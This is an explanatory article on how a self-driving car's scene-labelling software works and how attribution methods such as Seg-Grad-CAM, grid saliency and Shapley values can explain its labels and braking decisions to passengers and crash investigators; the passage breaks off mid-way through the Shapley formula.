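# Explaining what a self-driving car saw, to passengers and crash investigators

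## How a self-driving car labels a scene, and what there is to explain

The software in a self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a person for at least part of a trip. To do this, it has to work out from cameras and other sensors where the road runs, which shapes are people, and what is moving and how fast. Engineers call this work perception. Much of it relies on neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A common perception task is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image a class from a fixed list, such as road, car or pedestrian. *M2S-RoAD* (2025), a paper on detecting road damage, defines the task to include labelling the points that a laser scanner records.

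A passenger may want to know why the car stopped on an empty street, and a crash investigator may want to know why it didn't stop before a crash. Neither can find the answer by inspecting the network, because it computes its output from millions of learned numbers. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) attributes the opacity of such networks to their size and high level of abstraction.

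### From sensors to a driving decision

The classic design for a self-driving car is a chain of separate programs for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey, describes this chain as the dominant design for more than two decades.

When a pedestrian steps off a kerb, the camera records a patch of coloured pixels, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, records a cluster of points at the same spot. Perception software labels the patch "person" and draws a box around it. A tracker links that box to boxes from earlier moments to calculate the person's speed and direction. Prediction software projects that movement a few seconds ahead. The planner compares the prediction with the car's intended path and sets a lower speed, and the control software applies the brakes. An early mistake can affect every later step. If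 perception labels the patch "pole", the car may drive on even if the tracker and planner work perfectly.

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says that lidar captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras capture street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and detects objects through rain, fog or dust. A pixel label alone doesn't give distance, so the software needs lidar, radar or a separate depth estimate to tell whether a "person" in a camera image is 5 metres away or 50.

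Segmentation also works beside object detection, which finds countable objects and puts a box around each. A box suits a car or a cyclist. It doesn't suit a road surface, which has no natural outline to box, and this is where labelling pixels is most useful. Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, describe the division as one between "things", which a person can count, and "stuff", such as road, grass or sky, which nobody can. They distinguish three tasks:

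- Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class and nothing more. Four pedestrians standing close together become a single "person" region.
- Instance segmentation gives each countable object its own outline, so the four pedestrians stay separate, but it leaves out the road and the sky.
- Panoptic segmentation gives each pixel both a class and an object number. It covers the whole scene, keeps the pedestrians apart and allows no overlaps.

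How the software labels a scene affects what anyone can later learn from the stored record. A semantic map can confirm that the software labelled some pixels "person", but it can't show whether the software separated a child from the adult beside her.

### How one pixel gets its label

For each pixel, the network gives every class a score. A pixel might score 2.0 for person, 1.5 for pole and 0 for road. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The three powers are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which add up to 12.87, so the probabilities are about 0.57 for person, 0.35 for pole and 0.08 for road. The software labels the pixel "person" because that class has the highest probability.

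A coloured map then shows that pixel in the colour for persons, just as it would if the probability were 0.99, and leaves out the 0.35 for pole. The formula also doesn't guarantee that 57 percent of pixels given a probability of 0.57 for person will turn out to be persons.

Giving each pixel its most probable label is a design choice. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019) compares this default with a rule that first divides each probability by how common the class is. Suppose persons fill 1 percent of the training pixels and road fills 40 percent, and the network gives a pixel 0.10 for person and 0.90 for road. The default rule picks road. Dividing gives 10 for person and 2.25 for road, so the alternative rule picks person. For rare classes, the alternative overlooks far fewer objects but produces many more false alarms. *Application of Decision Rules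 for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) found that the two rules agreed on most pixels of a street scene but differed on the rare classes, where the alternative drew objects larger and mislabeled isolated pixels. So part of the reason a region got its label can be a setting that an engineer chose, which can't be seen in the image.

### Why a good average can hide a missed pedestrian

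Researchers generally grade segmentation by intersection over union, or IoU, and *FRED* (2026), a paper on flooded roads, still describes it as the usual measure. IoU is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, divided by the area that either covers. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network labels 120 pixels "person", 80 of them correctly, the union is 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels and the IoU is 80/140, or about 0.57. A perfect match scores 1. Researchers usually compute IoU for each class and report the mean.

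Cityscapes, a collection of street images from 50 cities, mostly German, became a standard test for driving. Its scoring rules count pixels over the entire test set. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) warned in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that this favours objects that fill a large part of the image. For example, a test might contain two pedestrians, one nearby who covers 9,000 pixels and one far off who covers 100. A network that outlines the near one perfectly but misses the other entirely would score 9,000/9,100, or 0.99, for the class "person".

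Averaging over classes makes the error look even smaller. Cityscapes scores 19 classes, so a network that never found a person would still average about 0.81 if its IoU were 0.85 on each of the other 18.

Cordts and colleagues proposed a second measure that weights pixels so that every object counts equally, regardless of size. On the two pedestrians it gives 0.5. They also tested both measures on correct labels that they had reduced to half resolution and enlarged again. Ordinary IoU hardly changed, but the object-weighted score clearly fell because the resizing distorted small objects most. Kirillov and colleagues' panoptic quality also scores whole objects. It matches a predicted object to a real one only if their IoU exceeds 0.5, and it penalises every unmatched object. More recently, *DSRS* (2026) reports both a score over the whole dataset and an average over individual objects.

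Even an object-by-object score counts a missed toddler in the lane the same as a missed pedestrian behind a fence. *EPSM* (2025) criticises common perception measures, including IoU, for ignoring what kind of object the software missed and how fast things were moving. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) says the main safety goal when training pedestrian detectors is to miss fewer people, which is a different goal from a high average score.

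The test images also limit what can be learned from a benchmark score. The Cityscapes team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, so a score is weak evidence of how a network will label a wet road at dusk. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96 percent of pixels. For a crash investigator, a network's overall score matters much less than what the network did with one object in one second of driving.

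### Three questions about one scene

"Explain what the car saw" can mean at least three things: explain what the software concluded about the scene, why it concluded that, or why the car then acted as it did. Suppose a car brakes hard near a plastic bag. The software may have labelled the bag "pedestrian" because of its shape or because there was a zebra crossing under it. But the car may have braked because the planner was reacting to a cyclist further on.

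A coloured segmentation map shows only which label the software gave each region. Researchers use attribution methods to investigate why a region got its label. These methods score how much each part of the input contributed to a chosen output. The decision to brake comes at a later stage, so explaining it requires knowing what information the planner received and how it used it.

In an early proposal, *Visual Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving Using Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Hofmarcher, Unterthiner, Arjona-Medina and three colleagues tried to make that last step easy. They argued against end-to-end models, single networks that go from sensor data to a driving decision without separately built stages. They proposed a tiered system instead, in which segmentation was the main component and fed its output to a driving system that people could interpret. Their reasons included legal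 and insurance questions as well as engineering. They also designed a segmentation network fast enough for the limited computers in production cars. If the driving software reads only the labelled map, the map is a complete record of the information it had. But the software never receives anything that the class list can't express.

In a simulator experiment described in *Rethinking Self-Driving*, Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to produce a segmentation map and a depth map from one camera image, then froze it and trained a driving network on its internal features. The driving network therefore based its decisions on those features rather than on the finished maps. In an unfamiliar simulated town, with unfamiliar weather and traffic, the car completed 62 percent of its trips, against 16 percent for a version that had never learned to segment or judge depth.

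In one failed trip, in light rain at sunset, the car only had to drive straight ahead, but it never set off. The segmentation and depth maps showed a vehicle in front of it that wasn't there. The low sun was reflecting off the wet road, and Li and colleagues remarked that the picture could fool human readers too. They attributed the failure to perception, because the software had wrongly detected a car and stayed still to avoid hitting it.

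That explanation is probably right, but the maps establish only that the software put a car where there was none. The reflection as its cause was a good guess by a person looking at the picture. The driving network also didn't use the segmentation map as input. It took its input from a layer deeper inside the shared network, so the phantom car and the standstill had a common source, but one may not have caused the other. Erasing the reflection and checking whether the car set off would have been a much stronger test.

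### Faithful and plausible, for passengers and for investigators

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually used, and plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. "The car stopped because of the reflection" is highly plausible, but it is faithful only if the reflection produced the phantom car and the phantom car kept the vehicle still. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, a network might recognise pedestrians partly by the pavement under their feet, and a faithful account of that would seem wrong to most people.

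Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, group the people who receive explanations by what they need. Lay users may be content with a simple account that requires little background knowledge, while developers prefer fine technical detail. To illustrate what investigators need, they use a case that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, calls the Molly problem. A girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her. There are no witnesses, so information about the causes has to come largely from what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on.

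A passenger has a few seconds, no training and usually one worry, which is whether the car has noticed the lorry. There may only be time for a short, reassuring signal. An investigator has months and needs complete evidence that can withstand questioning by a hostile expert, including the second-ranked label ("pole", at 0.35) and the frames in which the label flickered. Reassurance is useless to the investigator and can harm the passenger. Omeiza and colleagues warn that when people's trust doesn't match the car's real abilities, they either underuse it or rely on it beyond its limits. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful can easily cause that over-reliance.

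### How much of the readable scene is left

Since 2019 the industry has moved away from what Hofmarcher and colleagues wanted, though less completely than the phrase "end-to-end" suggests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term overloaded and notes that many such systems still contain structured descriptions of the scene. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes an intermediate family of "modular end-to-end" systems, in which perception, prediction and planning remain recognisable parts but engineers train them together towards a shared goal. The companies' own accounts describe three different arrangements.

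Waymo's software still produces a readable scene while the car drives. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large model that is trained end to end but also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these outputs for safety checks on the road, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, engineers who know what was in a scene can compare it with the object output to see what the software missed. But *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that the part of the model that produces driving actions receives "embeddings" as well as objects. These are strings of numbers whose meaning the network learned for itself, so an investigator could read the object list and still miss the reason for the car's decision.

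Tesla has moved furthest from explicit labelling. Its head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), said in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* that a single network now takes in video and produces the next driving action, with no explicit perception of vehicles or road edges in between. Engineers can prompt the same network for objects, traffic lights or a three-dimensional reconstruction to help with debugging, but only the control actions drive the car. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, added that the company can attach such outputs during training and detach them on the road. The readable scene is a side product, much like the map in the wet-road experiment, so it too may show a lorry that played no part in the decision.

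In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the chipmaker NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system for the core driving in parallel with a classical safety system. A company manager told a summit in Japan in September 2026 that each system proposes a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates the two and selects one (Nikkei Business, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). A labelled scene from the classical system would then explain the car's movement only if the classical system's path was selected, so anyone reconstructing an event would first need to know which system's path the car followed.

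Whether self-driving systems will keep a readable scene is now a commercial dispute as well as a technical one. Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants also favour Waymo, and named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as going further towards a single network. Meanwhile, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz, which already has NVIDIA's paired systems in the CLA, signed a production deal in September 2026 to put software from the British company Wayve into future cars within two years.

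## Why part of an image got its label

When a car's software keeps a labelled scene, an investigator can see that it labelled a patch "pole" and then ask what in the image led to that label. Researchers already had attribution methods for image classifiers, networks that give a whole photograph one label, such as "dog". These methods score how much each part of the photograph contributed to the label and draw the scores over it as a heatmap, or attribution map. They have to be changed for street scenes because a segmentation network produces a score for "person" at every pixel, rather than one for the whole image.

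### Choosing a region and a class

A Cityscapes image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so with 19 classes a network computes about 40 million scores for it. An analyst could pick a single pixel and explain its score as if the network were a classifier. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*, a survey, say that this is easy but of little use, because a person would have to look through thousands of maps to understand one class in one image. The usual solution is addition. The analyst chooses a region R and a class, and adds up the scores that the network gave that class at every pixel in R:

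Y = Σ y(i,j), for all pixels (i,j) in R

Here y(i,j) is the raw score at one pixel, before the softmax turns it into a probability. Y is a single number, like a classifier's score for "dog", so the older methods work again.

The explanation depends on which part of the image and which class you choose to explain. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) explain a whole bus in one example and only its wheels in another. The class doesn't have to be the one that scored highest. If a patch scored 2.0 for person and 1.5 for pole, an investigator may well want both a map for "person", which shows the evidence behind the label, and a map for "pole", which shows the evidence behind the runner-up.

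A missed pedestrian is harder to explain because the network produced no "person" region to select. Someone has to outline the pedestrian by hand, then choose whether to map the evidence for "road", the label the network gave, or the little evidence for "person". The two maps can look completely different, so a heatmap in a crash report means very little unless the report also states which region and class it explains.

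What a good map would look like is also less clear for segmentation than for classification. Gipiškis and colleagues ask whether it should cover the whole object or only its boundary, and whether the most important pixels could lie outside the object. They think such maps are most useful when the segmentation is wrong.

### Following the gradient back

Most of this research uses convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers. Each layer has a set of feature maps, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. One map might have high numbers wherever there is something like a wheel. The gradient of Y at one cell of a feature map is the rate at which Y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.

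Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, used these gradients to adapt Grad-CAM, a popular tool for classifiers. Their version, Seg-Grad-CAM, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and compute Y for the chosen region and class.
2. Choose a layer, and compute the gradient of Y at every cell of every feature map A₁, A₂ and so on in that layer.
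3. Average the gradients over the N cells of each feature map. The average is that map's weight: αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂Y/∂Aₖ(u,v), summed over all cells (u,v).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: L(u,v) = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ(u,v)), summed over all maps k.

L is the heatmap, which the analyst enlarges and lays over the image.

Vinogradova and colleagues tried this on Cityscapes with a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges it again. The heatmaps varied greatly by layer. Those from early layers showed edges, while those from later layers looked increasingly like the finished segmentation, which the analyst already has. The layers in the coarse middle were the most informative. When the researchers made a heatmap for "sky" over the whole image, the brightest part was a tree. They suggested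 that trees may be good evidence for sky, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by removing the tree.

They also noticed that a heatmap for a single pixel can highlight places outside the pixel's receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect its score. Those places can't have contributed to the score.

The averaging in step 3 causes this. Suppose a feature map that responds to wheels has only two cells. The left cell covers a parked car, the right cell covers a bicycle, and both cells have the value 4. The analyst asks about the cyclist on the right. The left cell's gradient is 0 because changing that cell wouldn't affect the cyclist's score, and the right cell's gradient is 2. The average is 1, so Seg-Grad-CAM gives both cells 4 × 1 = 4, and the parked car lights up as brightly as the bicycle. If the left gradient were −2, the average would be 0 and the wheels would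 disappear from the explanation.

Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, fixed this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient. In the example, the parked car then gets 4 × 0 = 0 and the bicycle gets 4 × 2 = 8. Their full formula is

L = max(0, Σ Up[Pool(∂Y/∂Aₖ)] ⊙ Aₖ), summed over all maps k

where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. "Pool" summarises the gradients within small windows, by taking either their average or their maximum, and "Up" stretches the result back to full size. A window of one cell leaves every gradient as it is. If the window covers the whole map and takes the average, the method turns back into Seg-Grad-CAM. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposed a similar fix and also tried it on Cityscapes.

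There is little evidence that the fix helps. Hasany and colleagues compared both methods with RISE on a handful of photographs and medical scans. RISE hides random parts of an image (here 2,000 times) and records how the output changes. The Seg-XRes-CAM maps looked more like the RISE maps and stayed closer to the chosen region. But when the researchers kept only the highlighted part of a photograph of birds and ran the network again, some versions of the method left too little for the network to find the bird. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, note that the papers behind both methods validated them by visual comparison and never tested directly whether the highlighted pixels drove the prediction.

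Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) ran into the averaging problem in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, using real driving images they had recorded with a camera that separates light into 25 bands. When they used Seg-Grad-CAM to explain the road-marking label, its map showed nearly every pixel in the scene contributing. The map looked sensible without the averaging.

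They didn't accept that as proof and asked whether the contributions add up, so that if a region's score is 50, the contributions across the image total 50. Neither Seg-Grad-CAM nor Seg-XRes-CAM meets this condition. Replacing negative values with zero is enough to break it, and also discards the evidence against a label. So brightness has no fixed meaning, and a bright patch in one network's heatmap may represent a smaller contribution than a dimmer patch in another's. That matters to an investigator who wants to compare a car's software before and after an update. To compare three networks, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues gave up on heatmaps and directly examined the feature maps and weights near the end of each network.

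The gradient method also works on lidar. In *Towards Explainable LiDAR Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation via Gradient Based Target Localization*, Kuriyal and Kumar (2024) sum the class score over a chosen set of laser points, then follow almost the same steps as Seg-Grad-CAM. They add up the gradients instead of averaging them, but each feature map still gets a single weight, so this method also can't weight a feature differently at different locations. On street scans, several early layers highlighted road and terrain points when the target class was "car". By the last layer, the heatmap nearly matched the predicted cars.

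Kuriyal and Kumar also reversed the sign of the gradients to find evidence against a label. Fence points counted against "car" in one scene, and ground points counted against "person" in another. Kuriyal and Kumar suggest that the network might label people better without the ground points. But a gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of deleting the whole ground.

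### Searching for the smallest image that keeps the label

The other method is to remove parts of the image and check whether the label stays the same. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* to search for the smallest part of the image that the network needs to label a region as it did.

The search uses a mask M that covers the image and holds a number between 0 and 1 at each place. Where M is 1, the original image x stays. Where M is 0, a neutral picture a, such as a single flat colour, replaces it. This neutral picture is the baseline. The altered image is therefore

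x′ = M·x + (1 − M)·a

and the computer looks for the mask that makes the following total as small as possible:

λ · (sum of M) + average over R of max(0, f(x) − f(x′))

The first term grows with how much of the image the mask keeps. The second is a penalty that grows as the region's probability falls below its original level, where f is the probability that the network gives the chosen class at a pixel. The penalty is never negative, so raising the probability above that level brings no further benefit. The constant λ sets the trade-off between keeping less of the image and preserving the network's confidence.

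Suppose a cyclist's pixels all have a probability of 0.9 for "rider", and hiding the bicycle lowers this to 0.6, giving a penalty of 0.3. If λ is 0.01 and the bicycle fills three cells of the mask, restoring it adds 0.03 to the total that the search minimizes but removes the 0.3 penalty, so the search keeps the bicycle. Restoring ten cells of sky would add 0.10 and remove no penalty, so the sky stays hidden.

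A variant answers a narrower question, and it is the one that Hoyer and colleagues used in their experiments. It always keeps the object itself and hides everything around it, then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that brings the original probability back:

x′ = M·x + (1 − M)·(the object alone on the baseline)

The resulting map shows what context the network needs, besides the object itself, to label the object. An empty map means the object alone is enough. Hoyer and colleagues often found empty maps for large, clearly visible cars and pedestrians.

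Such a map is better supported than a gradient heatmap because the network actually ran on the altered images. But the search may stop before it reaches the smallest mask, and Hoyer and colleagues found that it generally kept more than the network needed. The result also depends on the baseline, since a street scene filled with flat grey is unlike anything in the training data.

Removal methods are also slow. *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision* (Mastroianni and Sager-Müller, 2024) timed four other methods on street images from Zurich. Grad-CAM took 4 seconds, and the two methods that remove parts of the image took 117 and 144 seconds.

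### Digits with planted backgrounds

Nobody knows in advance which surroundings a network relies on in a real street scene, so a context map can't be checked against a known answer. Hoyer and colleagues built a set of images for which the answer was known. Each showed a small handwritten digit, with one texture behind its upper half and another behind its lower half. In the biased versions, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one of the halves. That texture never appeared with any other digit in the strongly biased version, but sometimes did in the weakly biased one.

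They first checked that the networks had learned the planted link. On images without it, the networks' IoU for the biased digit clearly fell. A good context map should therefore highlight the background for that digit, specifically the half with the planted texture.

More than 90 percent of the background that grid saliency highlighted was in the correct half. For three gradient methods that the researchers adapted from image classification, the figure was about 50 percent, no better than guessing. One of the three, Integrated Gradients, detected that the background mattered for the biased digit about as well as grid saliency. But it also gave high values for digits with no planted link, so a user would struggle to tell a real bias from a false alarm.

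This is good evidence for the removal route, with two reservations. First, all three gradient methods measured gradients at the pixels of the image, so the experiment doesn't show how Seg-Grad-CAM would have done. Second, grid saliency missed part of the damage. Planting a texture behind the nines made the networks worse at fours, presumably because the two digits look alike and the texture now counted as evidence for nine. The maps for "four" showed none of this, because grid saliency only searches for surroundings that support a label, not those that count against it.

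### Riders, poles and a cow on a road

Hoyer and colleagues then applied the context variant to the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, using the segmentation network DeepLabv3+. For each region, they identified the classes in the highlighted surroundings. The table gives some of their results for correct and incorrect labels. Each row covers regions with a particular true class and a particular network label, so one image can count in several rows, as can one rider labelled partly "rider" and partly "person". The percentages are shares of all the highlighted context, and other classes make up the rest.

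| True class | Network's label | Images | Bicycle | Building | Vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% | 9% |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3% | 22% | 15% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| Pole | Pole | 410 | 2% | 23% | 28% |
| Pole | Building | 324 | 1% | 57% | 7% |
| Pole | Vegetation | 145 | 0% | 8% | 63% |

Cityscapes separates a "rider", such as a cyclist, from a "person" on foot, and the network evidently told them apart partly by the bicycle. Bicycles made up 22 percent of the context it needed when it labelled riders correctly, but 10 percent when it mistook riders for pedestrians. For pedestrians, the bicycle share rose from 3 to 18 percent when the network mislabelled them as riders. This is context bias, in which a network learns that certain things tend to appear together, and the surroundings then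 influence an object's label.

The table alone doesn't prove that a weak link to the bicycle caused the mistakes. The regions in the first two rows may differ in other ways. For example, parked cars may have hidden more of the bicycles near the regions that the network got wrong. The figures also leave out every object whose context map was empty, so they show which surroundings mattered when any did, but can't be used to estimate how often surroundings mattered.

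The analysis also leaves out small objects. The mask for Cityscapes had only 16 by 32 cells, each covering 64 by 64 pixels, so a distant pedestrian who fills 100 pixels would take up about a fortieth of one cell. For this reason, Hoyer and colleagues dropped all regions under 625 pixels from the analysis of errors and all objects under 10,000 pixels from their main statistics. Crash investigators may most need to know why the software missed someone who was still far away, but the method is weakest for people who appear that small in the image.

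Hoyer and colleagues' clearest example is an image of a cow standing on a road, from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The network labelled the cow "horse", and the context map for "horse" highlighted the road. When the researchers replaced everything around the animal with a flat colour, the network labelled the same pixels "cow".

That second step makes the explanation convincing because it uses a counterfactual, a changed version of the scene that reveals whether the output would have been different. It shows that the surroundings changed the label from "cow" to "horse", and the map shows that the road was the part that mattered. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the error to the training data, in which horses are on roads more often than cows are. This is probably true, but testing it would mean retraining the network with more cows on roads.

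In another example, a Cityscapes image, the network labelled a cyclist's legs "rider" and the upper body "person". The researchers made a context map for each part, and the bicycle lit up only in the map for the legs. The maps are weaker evidence than they seem that the network failed to connect the upper body with the bicycle.

But the second map was made to find support for "person", and a bicycle is evidence against "person". A method that finds only supporting evidence would leave the bicycle dark even if the network had given it plenty of weight but other evidence had outweighed it. Mapping the same upper body for the class "rider" would be more informative. If the bicycle lit up in that map, the network had used it and still reached the wrong label.

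A third case involved a pedestrian with a pushchair. The network labelled the arms, head and shoulders "rider" and the rest of the body "person". The map for "rider", unlike the map for "person", highlighted the arms and the handles of the pushchair. Hoyer and colleagues concluded that the position of the arms was a likely cause, possibly together with handles that resemble a bicycle's. They were right to be cautious because the resemblance to a bicycle was their own reading of the picture.

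### Attention maps in newer networks

Many newer segmentation networks are transformers. A transformer cuts an image into patches, and at each layer it updates every patch by mixing in information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. These weights look like an explanation of the label because they record which patches fed into which. *VaViT* (2026), which applies a plain transformer to lidar scans from cars, illustrates this by taking a single point on a car and shading the other points by the attention between each of them and that point.

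Attention rollout, a popular method, traces information from the last layer back to the first by multiplying the tables of attention weights from successive layers. This only works if the tables are square, with as many patches going in as coming out. SegFormer, a widely used segmentation transformer, condenses the patches in its first three stages to save computation, so those tables are rectangular. *CanopyFormer* (Fernando, Ginige and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use rollout only in the fourth and last stage, where a 256 by 256 pixel image has shrunk to an 8 by 8 grid.

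Their experiment is a warning about attention maps in general. They trained SegFormer to find forest in aerial photographs, adding a penalty whenever its attention map didn't match the true outline of the forest. The share of the forest that the map covered rose from 3 percent to 75 percent, and the segmentation became only slightly less accurate. Deleting the quarter of the patches with the most attention then lowered the network's score for forest by 12.1 percent, while deleting random patches lowered it by 33.0 percent. The map looked right but highlighted patches that mattered less than random ones, so it was plausible but not faithful.

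*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) introduces GradSkip, which combines attention with gradients. A transformer layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads, and a bypass that carries each patch forward unchanged. GradSkip gives more weight to heads that affect the output strongly and concentrate on few patches, whereas rollout treats all heads alike. It also estimates how much of the result came through the bypass. On SegFormer, with a large collection of everyday scenes, GradSkip's maps had a mean overlap (IoU) of 0.371 with the true regions, against 0.241 for the best of ten other methods. It needed about one seventeenth of that method's computation.

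However, overlap with the true region is a questionable measure of an explanation. Maps score well for highlighting the object, so a map would score badly if it correctly showed that the road made the model label a cow as a horse. Buratti and colleagues did test whether the highlighted pixels affected the output, but only on image classifiers. For segmentation, their results show that GradSkip draws neater maps with little computation.

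### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

Dreyer and colleagues complain that heatmaps for segmentation often just resemble the segmentation itself. If the network labels a bus, a heatmap that highlights the bus adds little information. *Explainable LiDAR 3D Point Cloud Segmentation and Clustering* (2025), a paper on lidar scans of air turbulence behind aircraft, even calls such heatmaps redundant and recommends removing parts of the data to see what changes.

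Removal helps most when the evidence lies outside the object, as it did with the cow. Even then, the map shows only which part of the image mattered. The road might have mattered because it was grey, because it was flat and smooth, or because there was no grass. An engineer who wants to prevent the same mistake on a pale concrete farmyard needs to know which of these was the reason.

Dreyer and colleagues used a method called L-CRP to try to explain why a network gave part of an image its label. L-CRP starts with the score for the chosen region and passes it backwards through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer. It can also restrict this process to one channel, meaning one feature map and the pattern it responds to, and draw a separate heatmap for that channel. It then collects other images in which the same channel mattered most, so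 that a person can see what they share. In one photograph, a network had used a hurdle as evidence for the horse beside it, and L-CRP traced this to a channel that responded to vertical bars. This is more useful than a heatmap that only highlights the hurdle, because it suggests that fences and railings might have the same effect.

The researchers checked some of these findings by changing the image. For example, an object detector appeared to rely on dog features to find frisbees, and it missed the frisbee when they painted the dog out of a photograph. They also switched off the detector's dog channels without changing the image, and the frisbee score fell by about 6 percent. Switching off the same channels made no significant difference in photographs without a dog.

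L-CRP takes far more effort to use than a heatmap. For the U-Net that Dreyer and colleagues trained on Cityscapes, an analyst would have to study at least 22 percent of the channels to account for 80 percent of the attribution. Somebody also has to decide what each channel stands for, and a channel's example images don't always show the same thing. One channel in the object detector responded to bed blankets, bird feathers and the waves around boats.

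## Which kinds of object drove a decision

When a car brakes at a junction, a heatmap may highlight an area containing the traffic light, the car waiting under it and the shopfront behind them. Any of these could be the reason, and someone still has to name the objects in the bright patches. Class-level attribution scores whole kinds of object instead of pixels, so the result can be a sentence such as "mostly the traffic light, partly the car ahead". The model output being explained is usually the score for an action, such as "brake", rather than the score for the label of one region.

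### Adding up a heatmap class by class

The simplest way to estimate how much each kind of object contributed to a decision to brake is to take a heatmap for the "brake" score, lay a segmentation map over it and add up the pixel scores in each class. Suppose the road covers 40,000 pixels with an average score of 0.00001, and a traffic light covers 200 pixels with an average score of 0.001. The road's total is 0.4 and the light's is 0.2, so the road seems to matter twice as much, even though the average traffic light pixel scores 100 times as high as the average road pixel.

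Large classes get large totals even from noise, because tiny scores on every pixel add up over a surface that fills a third of the picture. Dividing each total by the number of pixels fixes this, but it can rank small classes too high. If five pixels of a distant pole average 0.002, the pole ranks above the traffic light, although its total is only 0.01. The total estimates how much of the score came from a class, while the score per pixel shows how concentrated the evidence was. A class that ranks high on both is much more likely to have driven the decision than a class that ranks high on only one.

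Any fault in the heatmap carries over to both numbers. The totals mean little unless the pixel scores add up to the network's output, and Seg-Grad-CAM's scores don't. Evidence for and against braking can also cancel out. If a car's brake lights contribute +0.3 and the rest of the car contributes −0.3, the total for "car" is zero.

The segmentation map may be wrong too. If the network labelled the traffic light "building", the light's score counts towards the buildings' score. An investigator is likely to face this problem when examining a scene that the car misread.

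### Sharing out a "brake" score

Researchers can do without a heatmap by hiding whole classes and running the network again. Suppose a scene contains a red light, a car ahead and the road, and an analyst paints grey over whichever of them should be absent. The network gives these scores:

| Classes left visible | "Brake" score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Car | 0.30 |
| Road | 0.10 |
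| Light and car | 0.80 |
| Light and road | 0.45 |
| Car and road | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.90 |

An obvious way to measure a class's influence is to hide it from the full scene and see how far the score drops. Hiding the light lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.35, a drop of 0.55. Hiding the car lowers it by 0.45, and hiding the road lowers it by 0.10. These drops add up to 1.10, but the three classes together raised the score by only 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90.

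The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides up exactly 0.80. Imagine that the classes enter an empty picture one after another. Each class gets the average of what it adds to the score, taken over every possible order of entry. As a formula, the share of class i among n classes is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all groups S of the other classes

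where v is the score from the table, |S| is the number of classes in the group, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group enters before i.

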